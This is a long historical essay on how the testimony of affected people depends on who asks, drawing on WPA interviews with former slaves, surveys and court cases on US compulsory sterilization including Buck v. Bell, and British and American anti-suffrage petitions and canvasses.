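If Douglass was right, former slaves should have spoken more harshly about slavery to people they had less reason to fear. Interviews from the 1930s allow a test of this, though they were not designed for it. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a government jobs programme within the Works Progress Administration (WPA), sent out-of-work writers and other staff to interview former slaves. White people conducted about 1,900 of the 2,358 interviews, according to *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*, a Yale undergraduate thesis (Kambhampati 2018).

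By the time of the interviews, slavery had been over for seventy years, but the South was still segregated and most of the former slaves were poor. The Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* notes that some interviewers came from families that had owned slaves, and that some former slaves mistook their interviewer for an official who might help them with money. Israel Massie, a minister in Virginia, said, "I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin' 'cause I'm skeer'd to make enemies". Mississippi History Now's *WPA Slave Narratives* quotes a woman who was afraid of saying anything that would "get me in bondage again".

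Susan Hamlin of Charleston gave two interviews, one to a Black interviewer and one to a white woman, Jessie Butler. According to History Matters, a teaching website that publishes both, the interviewers worked from a common set of questions. Hamlin thought Butler was from the welfare office, which had given her money before it closed, and Butler did not correct her. In *Interview with Ex-Slave*, Butler's account, Hamlin says that her owner, a banker named Edward Fuller, was a good man whose death made the slave children cry and scream. Her master had kept the wages she earned by minding children. Butler asked, "Don't you think that was fair?" and Hamlin agreed.

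In the other interview, *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*, Hamlin describes owners hanging women from ceilings to whip them, and a man selling a bride the morning after her wedding. She also says Fuller's household whipped a washerwoman called Clory so badly that Hamlin expected her to die. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on childbirth. Hamlin told Butler that owners looked after their slaves because weak workers cost them money, but she told the Black interviewer that a woman who gave birth at eight in the morning had to be back at work by noon.

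Hamlin's two accounts share many plain facts. Fuller ran a bank, the family lived on St. Philip Street, her mother had three boys and three girls, and they all went to Aiken during the war. Even with Butler, Hamlin mentioned owners who sold babies while the mothers screamed, though she said Fuller never did. The accounts differ most in how much cruelty she described and how she judged the white people responsible.

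Interviewers and officials then decided what to keep. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) discusses a history by Catherine Stewart, who found that interviewers and officials argued over how much to ask about slavery and how far to trust the answers. The historian George Rawick compared early drafts of Texas interviews with the versions that reached Washington and found that most of what editors had cut offended white people's ideas about how Black people should behave towards them. In Mississippi, officials broke the project's rules by withholding some of the bluntest narratives.

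The historian Paul Escott measured the effect of the interviewer's race in *Slavery Remembered* (1979). He read all the WPA interviews and some earlier ones from Fisk University, and coded the answers by hand. Kambhampati later used a computer to count words in 1,463 interviews for which the interviewer's race was known. Black interviewers conducted 286 of them.

| | White interviewers | Black interviewers |
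|---|---|---|
| Former slaves who rated their food as good (Escott) | 72% | 46% |
| Former slaves who expressed unfavourable attitudes to their masters (Escott) | 26% | 39% |
| "Whips", "whipped" or "whipping", uses per interview (Kambhampati) | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| The same words, Arkansas only | 0.29 | 2.46 |
| Names for the Ku Klux Klan, uses per interview | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| "Happy", uses per interview | 0.17 | 0.12 |

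All these differences are in the direction Douglass would have expected, although the one for "happy" could easily be due to chance. But nobody assigned interviewers at random. Black interviewers did 46 of the thesis's 50 usable interviews from Florida and only 5 of its 244 from South Carolina, so some of the overall gap may reflect differences between states. The Arkansas figures avoid this problem, and they show a much larger gap in talk of whipping.

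Word counts are a crude measure, since "he whipped us" and "he never whipped us" count the same. Kambhampati also tried to score how favourably people spoke of their masters, but the method failed. The written record may also differ for reasons other than the speaker's caution. Black interviewers wrote longer texts on average (about 1,020 words against 740), perhaps because they recorded more of what they heard. A white interviewer could have heard about a whipping and left it out.

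The interviewer's race did not affect every answer. Herman Lantz found no sign that it changed former slaves' overall reports of family relationships. In Escott's figures, 61 percent of those who spoke to a Black interviewer expressed no unfavourable attitude towards their former master, and some of them may have meant what they said.

Jack and Rosa Maddox, a married couple in Dallas, disagreed about slavery in a joint 1937 interview, which the history website Not Even Past reprints. Jack's owner had starved, chained and beaten him. He said he was better off free and would now say so anywhere, even in court, because white people had "done done all to me they can". According to Jack, Rosa thought freedom had only left them free to starve. Her owner had rarely whipped anyone and had let her play until she was nine. Yet when Jack said white men took enslaved women by force, Rosa agreed at once.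 They largely agreed on what slavery had allowed owners to do. Rosa's kinder view of it came from a childhood so unusual that the neighbours joked about her owner's "free" slaves.

The claim that enslaved people were content was still being taught in 1998, when members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans told a college class in North Carolina that, according to the WPA interviews, "70 percent of slaves were satisfied with their lives in captivity". Even if the count was accurate, they ignored the risks of speaking frankly to a white interviewer in the segregated South.

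### How much a statement under pressure is worth

A hypothetical example shows how little a listener may learn from a slave who says he is content. Suppose owners punish slaves who complain. A contented slave says "I am content" 95 percent of the time and complains the other 5 percent, perhaps after a quarrel. A discontented slave, out of fear, also says "I am content" 80 percent of the time and complains only 20 percent.

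The weight of a statement depends on how much more often one kind of person makes it than the other, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For "I am content" the ratio is 95 to 80, which favours contentment by a factor of only 1.19. For a complaint it is 20 to 5, which favours discontent by a factor of 4. A visitor who starts out thinking that a slave has a 50 percent chance of being content should raise that to only 54 percent if the slave says he is content. If the slave complains, the visitor should put the chance of discontent at 80 percent.

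Asking more people does not solve the problem. On a plantation where half the enslaved people are discontented, about 88 percent will say they are content. The visitor would hear the same proportion say so on a plantation where everyone was discontented and slightly more afraid. To tell the two plantations apart, he would need to know how often frightened people hide their feelings, and he cannot learn that by asking them.

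Complaints therefore deserve much more weight than expressions of contentment when people can suffer for complaining. Hammond gave more weight to expressions of contentment. The same reasoning applies to other people who depend on those asking the questions, including patients surveyed about their own sterilization.

Where complaining brings a reward, a statement of contentment is stronger evidence than a complaint. If contented people complain 80 percent of the time and discontented people 95 percent, a complaint favours discontent by a factor of only 1.19. James Williams had a reason to tell abolitionists the kind of story they wanted. Black interviewers in the 1930s may have encouraged complaints too. Hamlin told Butler that a man from the government had come about a month earlier, had kept asking whether white people did this or that, and had given her a dime. He may have been the Black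 interviewer, though Hamlin may also have been telling Butler, a white woman, what she wanted to hear. The two interviews show that Hamlin's answers depended on her listener. To decide which interview to believe, a reader has to ask which interviewer had more power over her. Butler had more because she was white and seemed to come from the welfare office, while the man had only given Hamlin a dime.

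## Compulsory sterilization and the people subjected to it

Compulsory sterilization is surgery that a state orders to stop a person from having children. According to *Carrie Buck's Daughter* (Gould, 1984), Indiana passed the first American law in 1907, and more than thirty states had one by the 1930s. Surgeons usually performed a vasectomy on men and a salpingectomy, which closes the fallopian tubes, on women. Most patients lived in state institutions, where doctors had classed them as insane, epileptic or "feeble-minded", a loose term that could cover anyone from a severely disabled child to an unmarried mother. *States of Eugenics* (Wellerstein, 2011) counts 63,643 operations between 1907 and 1964 and adds that many more probably went unreported. California accounted for about 20,000.

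The reform proposed in this dispute was sterilization. Eugenicists wanted to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, and many Progressives, who believed that better laws could improve society, agreed with them. They argued that states should begin sterilizing people whom doctors judged unfit.

Eugenicists surveyed sterilized patients and published the answers as evidence that the patients did not mind. The common claim that nobody listened to the victims does fairly describe the trial that made compulsory sterilization legally secure.

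### Carrie Buck's trial

Carrie Buck grew up with foster parents, John and Alice Dobbs, in Charlottesville, Virginia. In 1923 she became pregnant and said that the Dobbses' nephew had raped her. The Dobbses took the pregnancy as a sign of promiscuity, and therefore of feeble-mindedness. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* describes how they asked a court to commit her, at 17, to an institution. At the hearing, she appeared briefly before two doctors and a justice of the peace. Gould read the record and found no evidence against her except her foster parents' word. After giving birth to a daughter, Vivian, she joined her own mother, Emma, at the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded.

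Virginia had just passed a sterilization law, and the Colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, wanted the courts to approve it before he used it widely. He chose Buck from a list of sixteen patients and arranged for her state-appointed guardian to appeal Priddy's order to sterilize her. He hired Aubrey Strode, who had drafted the law, to defend the order. Buck's lawyer was Irving Whitehead, a supporter of sterilization who had sat on the Colony's board. The three men had known one another for years, according to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *Buck v. Bell*.

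At the trial in November 1924, Strode called more than a dozen witnesses, including four experts on eugenics. The others included a nurse, three teachers and the superintendent of an orphanage. Only two of these local witnesses had met Buck, and only one had dealt with her recently. A teacher said that Buck had sent flirtatious notes to boys. Arthur Estabrook, a eugenics researcher who had spent one day with the family, said that all three generations came from defective stock. Another expert, Harry Laughlin, had met none of the family and sent his evidence in writing.

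A Red Cross social worker testified that Vivian, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". She could not say what it was, and she admitted that knowing about the mother might have prejudiced her.

Carrie Buck's lawyer, Whitehead, called no witnesses and hardly challenged the state's, and nobody told the court that she had been raped. The legal historian Paul Lombardo writes that a bystander might have seen "two lawyers working for Dr. Priddy and none for Carrie Buck".

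Buck's account would have mattered a great deal, because the state treated her pregnancy as a symptom and she could have explained how she became pregnant. This would have been first-hand testimony on a central fact, and a judge could have seen its relevance whatever he thought of her opinions on heredity.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927 by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the country could ask its best citizens to die for it, it could ask for lesser sacrifices, "often not felt to be such by those concerned", from people who drained its strength. The quoted phrase was a claim about how patients felt, but no patient had given evidence. The Colony's new superintendent, John Bell, sterilized Buck that October and released her a month later.

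Lombardo met Buck near the end of her life. He told Gould that she read a newspaper every day and helped a friend with crossword puzzles, and that mental health professionals who examined her had found her neither mentally ill nor retarded. He also found school reports for her daughter, Vivian, who mostly got Cs, which her school defined as "good", and was on the honour roll in April 1931. She later failed mathematics and spelling and had to repeat a term, but did well the second time. She died at eight. The social worker eventually denied having examined Vivian or called her feeble-minded. Much less evidence survives about Emma, but Lombardo concluded that none of the three was an "imbecile", the word Holmes had used for them all.

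A judge might not have believed Buck. The label "feeble-minded" gave the state a reason to sterilize her and other people a reason to discount what she said. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage girl who told her local religious leader in 1928 that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her. Doctors at the state hospital diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilized her. After her release, the religious leader admitted that another relative had probably been selling her for sex.

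Priddy had been sterilizing women at the Colony before any law clearly allowed it, and did not immediately tell some of them that they could no longer have children. In 1917 George Mallory sued him for sterilizing his wife, Willie, which Mallory said was against her will. The jury accepted Priddy's claim that the operation was medically necessary. The appeal court upheld the verdict but freed the family members whom the Colony still held. The Mallorys' complaint led officials to strengthen their legal defences, and the operations went on. After the case, Strode drafted laws to protect superintendents from such suits, and the 1924 law included formal safeguards meant to help it survive a challenge.

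### The California survey

While Buck's case was moving through the courts, the financier Ezra Gosney and the biologist Paul Popenoe were studying sterilization in California. Gosney paid for the work, and Popenoe did much of it. They used questionnaires and interviews, and published a book and eighteen papers, including one on what patients thought of the operation and another on what their relatives thought.

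*The Case for Sterilization* (Whitney, 1934) relied heavily on their results. Leon Whitney, a former executive secretary of the American Eugenics Society, told readers that his book was advocacy. He reported that people who had chosen sterilization were satisfied and even grateful. Of 173 people whom the state had sterilized compulsorily, one-seventh, or about 25, regretted it. The rest were "either well pleased or not dissatisfied". All 173 were psychiatric patients, which Whitney thought made the result more impressive, since one might expect such people to be unusually troubled.

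His phrase groups people who praised the operation with people who merely did not complain. The sample also covered only a small part of the roughly 6,000 operations in Gosney and Popenoe's book. A survey can include only the former patients whom researchers can find and who are willing to answer, and a questionnaire works badly for anyone who reads with difficulty. Nobody could follow up the written replies with more searching questions either, as Whitney acknowledged.

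Gosney and Popenoe had a stake in the answers they received. In 1928 Gosney founded the Human Betterment Foundation, with Popenoe's help, to promote sterilization. They depended on hospital superintendents for information, and the superintendents decided whom to sterilize. A former patient could reasonably have thought that a letter from the two researchers came from the hospital, and a patient on parole had good reason not to sound bitter or unstable.

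Many patients had also faced a choice between sterilization and staying locked up. In the mid-1920s the Sonoma State Home, which performed more sterilizations than any other California institution, generally discharged only patients who had been sterilized. It made some exceptions when friends signed a $1,000 bond promising that the patient would not need state support. A patient who left Sonoma might sincerely say that she was pleased because she was comparing her life outside with her life inside. Her answer does not show that she would have chosen sterilization if she had been free to leave without it. Douglass had noticed a similar comparison among slaves who praised a master because others were worse.

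Eugenicists replied that the operations were done with consent. The Human Betterment Foundation's *Human Sterilization*, a pamphlet for the public, said that California institutions rarely operated without it. But the consent it describes came from "the parents, husband, wife, or next of kin". Fred Clark, the superintendent at Stockton State Hospital, wrote that very few relatives objected and that many asked for the operation. Wellerstein thinks such consent is best understood as "a form of legal insurance" for the hospitals, which sometimes made consent a condition of release.

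Relatives who approved sterilizations had interests of their own. *When California sterilized 20000 citizens* (Lake Tahoe News, 2016) describes Silvia, a 20-year-old Mexican-American mother whom the state placed in Pacific Colony in 1950. She had reportedly grown up in a violent home, and her mother, who apparently could not control her, approved her sterilization. The psychologist Philip Roos later told a federal court that parents often acted out of anxiety that a disabled child would become pregnant, and that their approval was "totally inadequate as a justification" (quoted in Wallace, *Sexual Sterilization of the Mentally Retarded*, 1984). Families also did not always agree as readily as the pamphlet claimed. Parents of Mexican-origin patients at Pacific Colony were among those who fought hardest to prevent the operation.

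The hospitals' figures are another reason to doubt that consent meant much. By 1950 Stockton had sterilized 2,669 people and Agnews State Hospital only 799. Both were large institutions for the mentally ill, and the superintendents of both said they obtained consent. Clark believed that vasectomy could improve a man's mental health. Leonard Stocking, who ran Agnews until 1931, thought heredity mattered little in psychology and showed no enthusiasm for the operation. Wellerstein attributes the difference between hospitals largely to superintendents' beliefs. If patients and families had been deciding freely, it would be odd for their wishes to match the superintendent's theories so closely.

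Whitney gave a further reason to distrust such answers. He wrote that feeble-minded people would "assent to almost anything and sign any papers presented to them", and that they could be made to say how much they had benefited or, in other hands, that they had been badly treated. He concluded that they needed the protection of the courts, which he thought they had. He did not apply this observation to the satisfaction he reported elsewhere in the book. His remark concerns the feeble-minded, so it does not directly discredit the answers of the 173 psychiatric patients, but it does undermine similar claims about places like Sonoma.

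Gosney and Popenoe also knew that patients' reports could mislead. They were sceptical of some doctors' belief that vasectomy made men younger and more vigorous, and observed in 1929 that a patient seemed to feel rejuvenated when he had "expected it and paid for it". They were willing to explain away favourable reports that supported a theory they did not share.

Their findings on sexual health are better supported. Of 109 women they studied, 78 noticed no change in their sex lives, 22 noticed an improvement and 9 a decline. Sixty-five men who had paid for private vasectomies gave similar answers, and they had no reason to try to please a hospital. The result was also anatomically plausible, because the operations leave the ovaries and testicles in place. No such check was available on whether patients accepted what the state had done to them. The 25 regretful patients deserve more weight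 than the 148 others, for the same reason that a slave's complaint is stronger evidence than his praise, so one-seventh is better read as a minimum for the share who felt regret than as an estimate of it.

### What people said after they had left

In 1962 the sociologist Georges Sabagh and the anthropologist Robert Edgerton published interviews with sterilized people who had left Pacific State Hospital, formerly Pacific Colony. Most disapproved of what the state had done. Both researchers had ties to the hospital, so the people they interviewed had some reason to be polite, which makes their disapproval more convincing.

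The two studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The 173 people in Popenoe's study had been psychiatric patients, while those in Sabagh and Edgerton's had been in an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The later interviews also took place when doctors had largely lost faith in eugenics. The way the researchers asked their questions probably explains part of the difference in results, but nobody can say how much.

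Edgerton's later work suggests why the operation mattered so much to people who had been out of the institution for years. According to Wallace's summary, they tried hard to pass as normal, and sterilization made that harder. Roos wrote that many people with intellectual disabilities saw it as a punishment, and that some did not distinguish it from castration. If a woman takes the operation to mean that the state thinks she should never be a mother, a survey about her physical health would not measure much of the harm.

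The timing of an interview can matter as much as who conducts it. In about 1973 a teenage boy at the Utah State Training School learned that staff had scheduled him for sterilization. He objected violently because he wanted children, but over time he decided there was little he could do and resigned himself to it. An interviewer who met him only after that might have recorded him as "not dissatisfied". Adaptive preferences form in this way, and his earlier protest is better evidence of what he wanted.

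Some people could not testify about their sterilization because they did not know about it. Bell's staff sterilized Carrie Buck's younger sister, Doris, in 1928 and told her the operation was for appendicitis. She married and tried for years to have a child. She learned the truth only around 1980, when a later director of the same hospital went through its records and found the sisters. Gould writes that she had wanted a child more than anything. If Popenoe had asked her in 1930 about her abdominal surgery, she might honestly have said she had no complaints.

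Charlie Follett was 14 when doctors at Sonoma gave him a vasectomy in 1945. They did not explain what they were doing, but other boys had already told him how much it hurt. In CNN's *California's Dark Legacy of Forced Sterilizations* (2012), he said it felt as if "they were pulling my whole insides out". Whitney had assured his readers that a vasectomy "need not be painful". Follett was speaking 67 years later, so his memory may have changed, but what the other boys told him suggests that his experience was not unusual.

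### Patients and prisoners in Oklahoma

Marion Woodson, a journalist and former head of Oklahoma's department of agriculture, was being treated for alcoholism at Eastern State Hospital in Vinita when the state passed a sterilization law for patients. He had privileges that few other patients had, including a typewriter. In 1932 Macmillan published his account of the hospital, *Behind the Door of Delusion*, under the name "Inmate, Ward 8". The disability rights magazine Ragged Edge (2002) reprints his chapter on the law.

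Woodson describes frightened and angry patients who gathered in small groups to discuss the law where attendants could not hear. One said, "If they do that to me they might as well kill me". Another threatened to kill whoever gave the order. A third man, whom the staff considered harmless, ran away. Few patients knew what the law contained, because newspapers avoided the subject. Woodson got a copy only by promising his doctor not to discuss it with anyone on the ward.

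The law required the superintendent to bring each case before a board, and it let the patient appeal to the courts. But patients had to pay for their own appeals, while the state paid for the superintendent's defence, and most patients had no money or could not get at what they had. One patient, a former farmer, said that his wife controlled his property, was seeing another man and wanted his farm. If so, she was unlikely to pay for a lawyer to get him out. Officials could also stop patients' letters, and had blocked several of Woodson's without giving a reason.

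The law applied only to patients who were about to leave, so someone who refused the operation could stay in the hospital for life, even if the superintendent considered him well enough to go home. A doctor Woodson respected argued for sterilizing women who became mentally ill after each childbirth, so that they could return to their families. Woodson answered that a woman sane enough to run a household was sane enough to decide this for herself, and that she should not have to decide in a place where her longing for home could "beat her down into despairing acceptance". This is also the main objection to the California survey. Woodson, himself a patient, published it two years before Whitney's book appeared.

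His chapter mixes good and bad evidence. His observations of his own ward are valuable, and he was right that doctors disagreed about which kinds of insanity ran in families. But he was wrong to say that sterilization often destroyed the attraction between men and women. He knew about the women's wards only through rumour, and filled the gap with his opinion that women thought about little except men. By 1938 Oklahoma had sterilized 236 women and 49 men, so the group he knew least about made up more than four-fifths of those sterilized.

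Oklahoma's prisoners were better able to fight sterilization. In 1935 the state passed a separate law for sterilizing people with repeated felony convictions. Inmates of the penitentiary at McAlester raised money and hired lawyers to challenge it. Jack Skinner's case reached the U.S. Supreme Court. He had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery.

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Court ruled for Skinner. It called marriage and procreation basic civil rights and warned that in "evil or reckless hands" the power to sterilize could make whole races disappear. But it decided the case on the narrower ground of equal protection and did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. The law covered thieves like Skinner but exempted embezzlers, although, as Wallace summarizes the ruling, the two had committed "intrinsically the same quality of offense".

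The prisoners' most obvious advantage over Buck was that they chose their own lawyers. They paid for their test case themselves, whereas the superintendent had set up hers in order to win it. They could also discuss the law with one another. People might have doubted the honesty of a man convicted of stealing chickens, but nobody argued that he was incapable of knowing whether he wanted children. Hospital patients who objected first had to persuade others that their diagnosis didn't make them incapable of knowing this.

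The law's wording also helped Skinner. His lawyers could point to its exemption for embezzlers, which any judge could see by reading the statute. The hospital law relied on the kind of medical opinion about heredity that the Supreme Court had already accepted in *Buck*, and a challenge to Oklahoma's version failed in the state's highest court in 1933. Skinner's victory is therefore weak evidence that judges had begun to listen to sterilized people, because he won without having to persuade the Court that he was a reliable witness.

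### People who wanted the operation

Not everyone who had the operation opposed it. Timothy, a 25-year-old white man, entered Stockton in the 1930s because of sexual encounters with other men, and consented to sterilization. Lake Tahoe News suggests he may have seen it as a way out of the hospital, or hoped it would help him control desires that doctors had told him were an illness. In either case, he might not have consented if society had left him alone.

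Whitney describes how prison officials in Indiana recruited volunteers for vasectomies before the state had a sterilization law. A doctor or warden would ask a man whether he could support the children he already had, then send for another prisoner who had undergone the operation and recommended it. Whitney had spoken to some of these men, and all of them said they were completely satisfied. They may well have been, and a fellow prisoner is a better source than a warden on how a vasectomy feels, but the officials started the conversation and chose which prisoner the man would hear from.

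People outside institutions provide clearer evidence. One California doctor told Whitney that he had sterilized 150 married men who wanted no more children. Whitney also met a woman with Huntington's disease, which passes on average to half of a sufferer's children. One of her two children already had symptoms. She and her husband had almost given up sex for fear of another pregnancy, and she wished that she had been sterilized as soon as the disease appeared. Nobody had pressed her to say this, and she had suffered the consequences of not being sterilized. She was also planning to have her son sterilized. In his case she was another relative consenting on someone else's behalf, and Whitney does not report what the son wanted.

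Some patients saw state programmes as a way to get an operation they could not afford or that private doctors would not perform. The historian Johanna Schoen, whom Wellerstein cites, places these programmes on a continuum, because they sometimes gave people control over reproduction and sometimes took it away. A few people came to Sonoma only to be sterilized and then went home.

This testimony supports making sterilization available but does little to support compelling it, since people who want the operation will have it without a law that forces them. Whitney thought married couples should consider sterilization "long and carefully" because they might later want another child. He told of a woman whose husband opposed her operation and left her five years later for someone willing to have children. He did not ask whether patients in state hospitals might also change their minds.

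### North Carolina and compensation

By the 1970s, sterilized people and their families were winning in court. Two Black sisters in Alabama, aged 12 and 14, were sterilized in 1973 without anyone explaining the operation to them or their parents. The family sued the federal government, which paid for family planning clinics. In *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), the judge found that officials had pressured many poor people into sterilization by threatening to take away their welfare benefits. He ordered the government to require informed consent and to stop paying for the sterilization of minors. In this case, testimony from affected people helped change the rules while sterilizations were still going on.

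In 1980, the American Civil Liberties Union sued the Lynchburg hospital in Virginia on behalf of its former patients, and a federal court ruled that their sterilizations had been lawful. The state then agreed in a settlement to look for survivors, tell them what the operation had done, and offer counselling and medical care. This made testimony possible for people who, like Doris Buck, had never known that they had been sterilized.

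North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974. Its governor apologized in 2002 after a newspaper investigated the state eugenics board's records. In June 2011 a task force appointed by a later governor held a public hearing in Raleigh to gather testimony on what the state owed the survivors. Thirteen people spoke, including survivors and relatives. The best known was Elaine Riddick, who had become pregnant through rape at 13. The board had called her feeble-minded, and a surgeon sterilized her in 1968 when she gave birth. Her story closely resembled Carrie Buck's.

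The state had already said that the programme was wrong, so the speakers did not have to prove it. They could show how it had harmed them and that some of its victims were still alive, which made it harder to treat the matter as history. In January 2012 the task force recommended paying each survivor $50,000, but the state senate refused to fund the plan that year. In 2013 the legislature set aside $10 million for survivors to share, the first compensation programme of its kind in the country. The testimony was not enough by itself, and the hearing's effect is difficult to separate from that of years of reporting and lobbying.

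Claimants then had to show that the state eugenics board had approved their operation. About 220 people qualified and eventually received roughly $45,000 each. The state rejected others whose doctors or county officials had sterilized them without going through the board. These claimants could describe what had happened to them as well as the successful ones could, but the board's files had no record of their operations. The rule guarded against false claims, but it also excluded people whom officials had sterilized with even less regard for procedure.

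Virginia followed in 2015 with payments of $25,000. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Let's compensate victims of California's forced sterilization program* urged California to act before its survivors died, and noted that many had been pressured into consenting. In 2021 California set aside $4.5 million for payments and accepted claims until the end of 2023.

California's programme also covered women sterilized in its prisons long after the old law was repealed. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* cites a 2013 investigation that found at least 144 sterilizations performed without proper consent between 2005 and 2012. A prison doctor told the reporter that the cost was small "compared to what you save in welfare". Researchers have since begun interviewing the women.

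## Women who campaigned against votes for women

Women who opposed votes for women founded national organizations, published their own periodicals and collected hundreds of thousands of signatures, whereas enslaved people who said they were content usually said so one at a time, to someone with power over them. These opponents, often called antis, were as much affected people as the suffragists, who campaigned for the vote. A rule that gives extra weight to women's testimony on this question therefore does not determine which women to believe.

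### The organizations

By 1908, British women who paid local taxes could vote in local elections, and women could serve on town and county councils, but no woman could vote for Parliament. The Women's National Anti-Suffrage League formed in London that July to oppose any change. The Countess of Jersey chaired it, the novelist Mrs Humphry Ward ran its literature committee, and Gertrude Bell, a traveller and archaeologist, was its secretary. The Anti-Suffrage Review (1908), the League's monthly, reported about 2,000 members in its first issue, and by March 1909 the League had more than eighty branches. It petitioned the House of Commons that month and eventually gathered 337,018 signatures. It later merged with a men's league. The Anti-Suffrage Review (1911) lists Lord Cromer, who had run Egypt for Britain, as president of the joint body and Lady Jersey as his deputy.

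The American movement was older. In 1882 thirteen Boston women formed a committee of "remonstrants", or protesters, to oppose letting women vote in town and city elections. According to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*, they wrote petitions, which sympathetic men read to legislators. In 1895 the committee became the Massachusetts Association Opposed to the Further Extension of Suffrage to Women. The word "further" exempted the right to vote for school committees, which women had held since 1879. In Ernest Bernbaum's collection *Anti-Suffrage Essays* (1916), the association's president, Katharine Balch, reported 36,761 members.

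In November 1911, women from several states met in a house on Park Avenue in New York and founded the National Association Opposed to Woman Suffrage. Its first president was Josephine Dodge, who had spent years setting up day nurseries for the children of working mothers. She already had contacts with the British anti-suffragists. In 1908 she and three other American leaders had written to *The Times* in London to support Ward's claim that the American suffrage movement was declining.

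### What they argued

Ward set out the League's case in the *Review*'s first issue. She argued that men had built the state and protected it with their physical strength, so they had to govern it, through "the rough and ready machinery of party-politics". Women were citizens too, "but in a more ideal and spiritual sense". They had made great progress in the past fifty years without the vote, and already had more public work than they could manage.

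The antis therefore described the vote as a burden. Lady Leigh, the president of the Birmingham branch, wrote that women who did their duty in the spheres already open to them could not also study the great imperial questions put to voters. Mrs Frederic Harrison, who ran a branch in Kent, asked what women could contribute to discussion of torpedo boats or the government of India.

Historians call this belief in different work for men and women the doctrine of separate spheres. The League still supported a role for women in public life. It promised to defend women's powers in local government with all its strength, and some of its women members had fought for those powers. The League held that women could properly vote on local matters such as schools and drains, but not on national ones such as the navy.

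Anti-suffragists in Massachusetts accepted women voting in school elections but opposed their voting in municipal elections, which the League in London was defending. Both groups appealed to women's nature, yet the limits each drew from it roughly matched the law where they lived. This may have been adaptive preference, or the women may simply have thought that things had gone far enough.

American anti-suffragists put more stress on a woman's independence from political parties. Alice George, a Wellesley graduate and a member of several reform bodies, argued that the average woman could serve best "by remaining a non-partisan". Balch cited a former president of the association who had spent twenty years on the State Board of Charities. A woman who belongs to no party can ask both for help, and neither has to treat her as a rival.

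Mrs Burgwin, a British anti-suffragist, supported a similar argument with her own experience. She had worked for thirty years to open public posts to women, and she said that MPs used to listen to her kindly and intelligently. After suffragettes, the militant wing of the suffrage movement, began disrupting the House of Commons, a sergeant who knew her made her sit outside a barrier until the Member she wanted came out and recognized her. She said she was "not treated in the same serious manner that I was two years ago".

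Burgwin was a good witness to how officials treated her. She blamed the suffragettes for it, and she may have been right. But a suffragist could accept her whole account and still conclude that women should have the vote, because Burgwin had lost her access to MPs through other women's actions and had no vote with which to make MPs listen.

Some of the antis' arguments did not depend on testimony. Suffragists often claimed that the vote would raise women's wages. In Bernbaum's collection, Sara White answered with figures from Colorado, where women had been voting for years. Women in private employment in Colorado earned on average 47 percent of what men earned, compared with 55.3 percent nationally and 62 percent in Massachusetts. This is a fair reply to anyone who promised that the vote would quickly close the gap, but it does not show that the vote lowered wages, since Colorado had different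 industries.

### Petitions and canvasses

The League said in every issue of the *Review* that a large majority of women did not want the vote. Politicians had given it a reason to try to prove this. H. H. Asquith, the prime minister, had asked for facts about what women thought, and the Conservative leader Arthur Balfour had said his support for women's suffrage would change greatly if women were proved not to want it.

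A petition was the easiest way to produce a large number. In November 1908 an MP told the Commons how many signatures suffrage petitions had received over the previous ten years. The figures printed in the *Review*, which omit 1900, total about 116,000, and the League's petition had nearly three times as many. But the yearly number had fallen from 39,079 in 1902 to 1,538 in 1907, while the suffrage campaign was growing. Suffragists had evidently turned to other methods, so signatures no longer measured their support.

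The Anti-Suffrage Review (1909) stressed that the League's signers were varied, including typists, mill hands, fishwives and charwomen. The women who collected the signatures agreed that people had been eager to sign. When a suffragist said that all the wardresses at Holloway prison wanted the vote, a League member went there and got 68 of the 72 to sign the petition. This disproved the suffragist's claim, but the wardresses were not typical working women, because they guarded suffragette prisoners.

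A canvass is better evidence than a petition because it also records the people who disagree. In 1910 Parliament was considering the Conciliation Bill, which would have given the parliamentary vote mainly to women who could already vote in local elections. The League began canvassing those women, mostly by postcard. In Godalming, Surrey, suffragists went from house to house and got a very different result, which Lady Chance reported in her letter to *The Spectator*, *Women and the Suffrage*.

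| Canvass | Who ran it | For | Against | Neutral | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several districts, results to November 1910 | The League | 2,520 | 9,845 | 2,763 | 5,808 |
| The same canvass, results to February 1911 | The League | 5,579 | 18,850 | 4,707 | 12,621 |
| Godalming and district | Suffragists | 612 | 61 | 118 | – |
| Hawkhurst, women with the local vote | Both sides | 11 | 70 | – | 13 |

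In Godalming, 91 percent of the women who took a side supported votes for women, compared with 23 percent in the League's later figures. *The Spectator*, which opposed women's suffrage, suggested that the difference arose partly because the suffragists had called in person while the League had used postcards. A correspondent pointed out in a correction in *The Spectator* (1910) that the League had also canvassed Bristol in person, but agreed that a personal canvass tends to favour the canvasser, especially among the poor. The interviews with former slaves in the 1930s also suggest that answers given in person tend to favour the questioner, which weakens both sides' figures.

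The League's *Review* reasoned that most of the 12,621 women who had not answered were probably opposed, since few suffragists would miss a chance to declare their support, and the Spectator's *The New Parliament and Woman Suffrage* (1911) repeated the argument. But a suffragist might equally have thrown away a postcard from the Anti-Suffrage League. Even if all the women who did not answer had wanted the vote, there would still have been slightly fewer supporters (18,200) than opponents (18,850).

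A bigger difficulty is that the wording of the question did not separate women who opposed woman suffrage from women who simply did not want to vote. The Spectator (1910) wrote that the League had asked women whether they "do or do not desire the Parliamentary vote", and then reported those who said no as "opposed to woman suffrage". A widow running a shop might have no wish to vote and no objection to her neighbour's voting. Lady Jersey complained to the League's council in 1908 that she had met many people who thought the vote silly for women, but said that if women wanted it, "by all means give the dear things the vote to play with". A woman with this view could easily have answered no on her postcard and been counted as an opponent.

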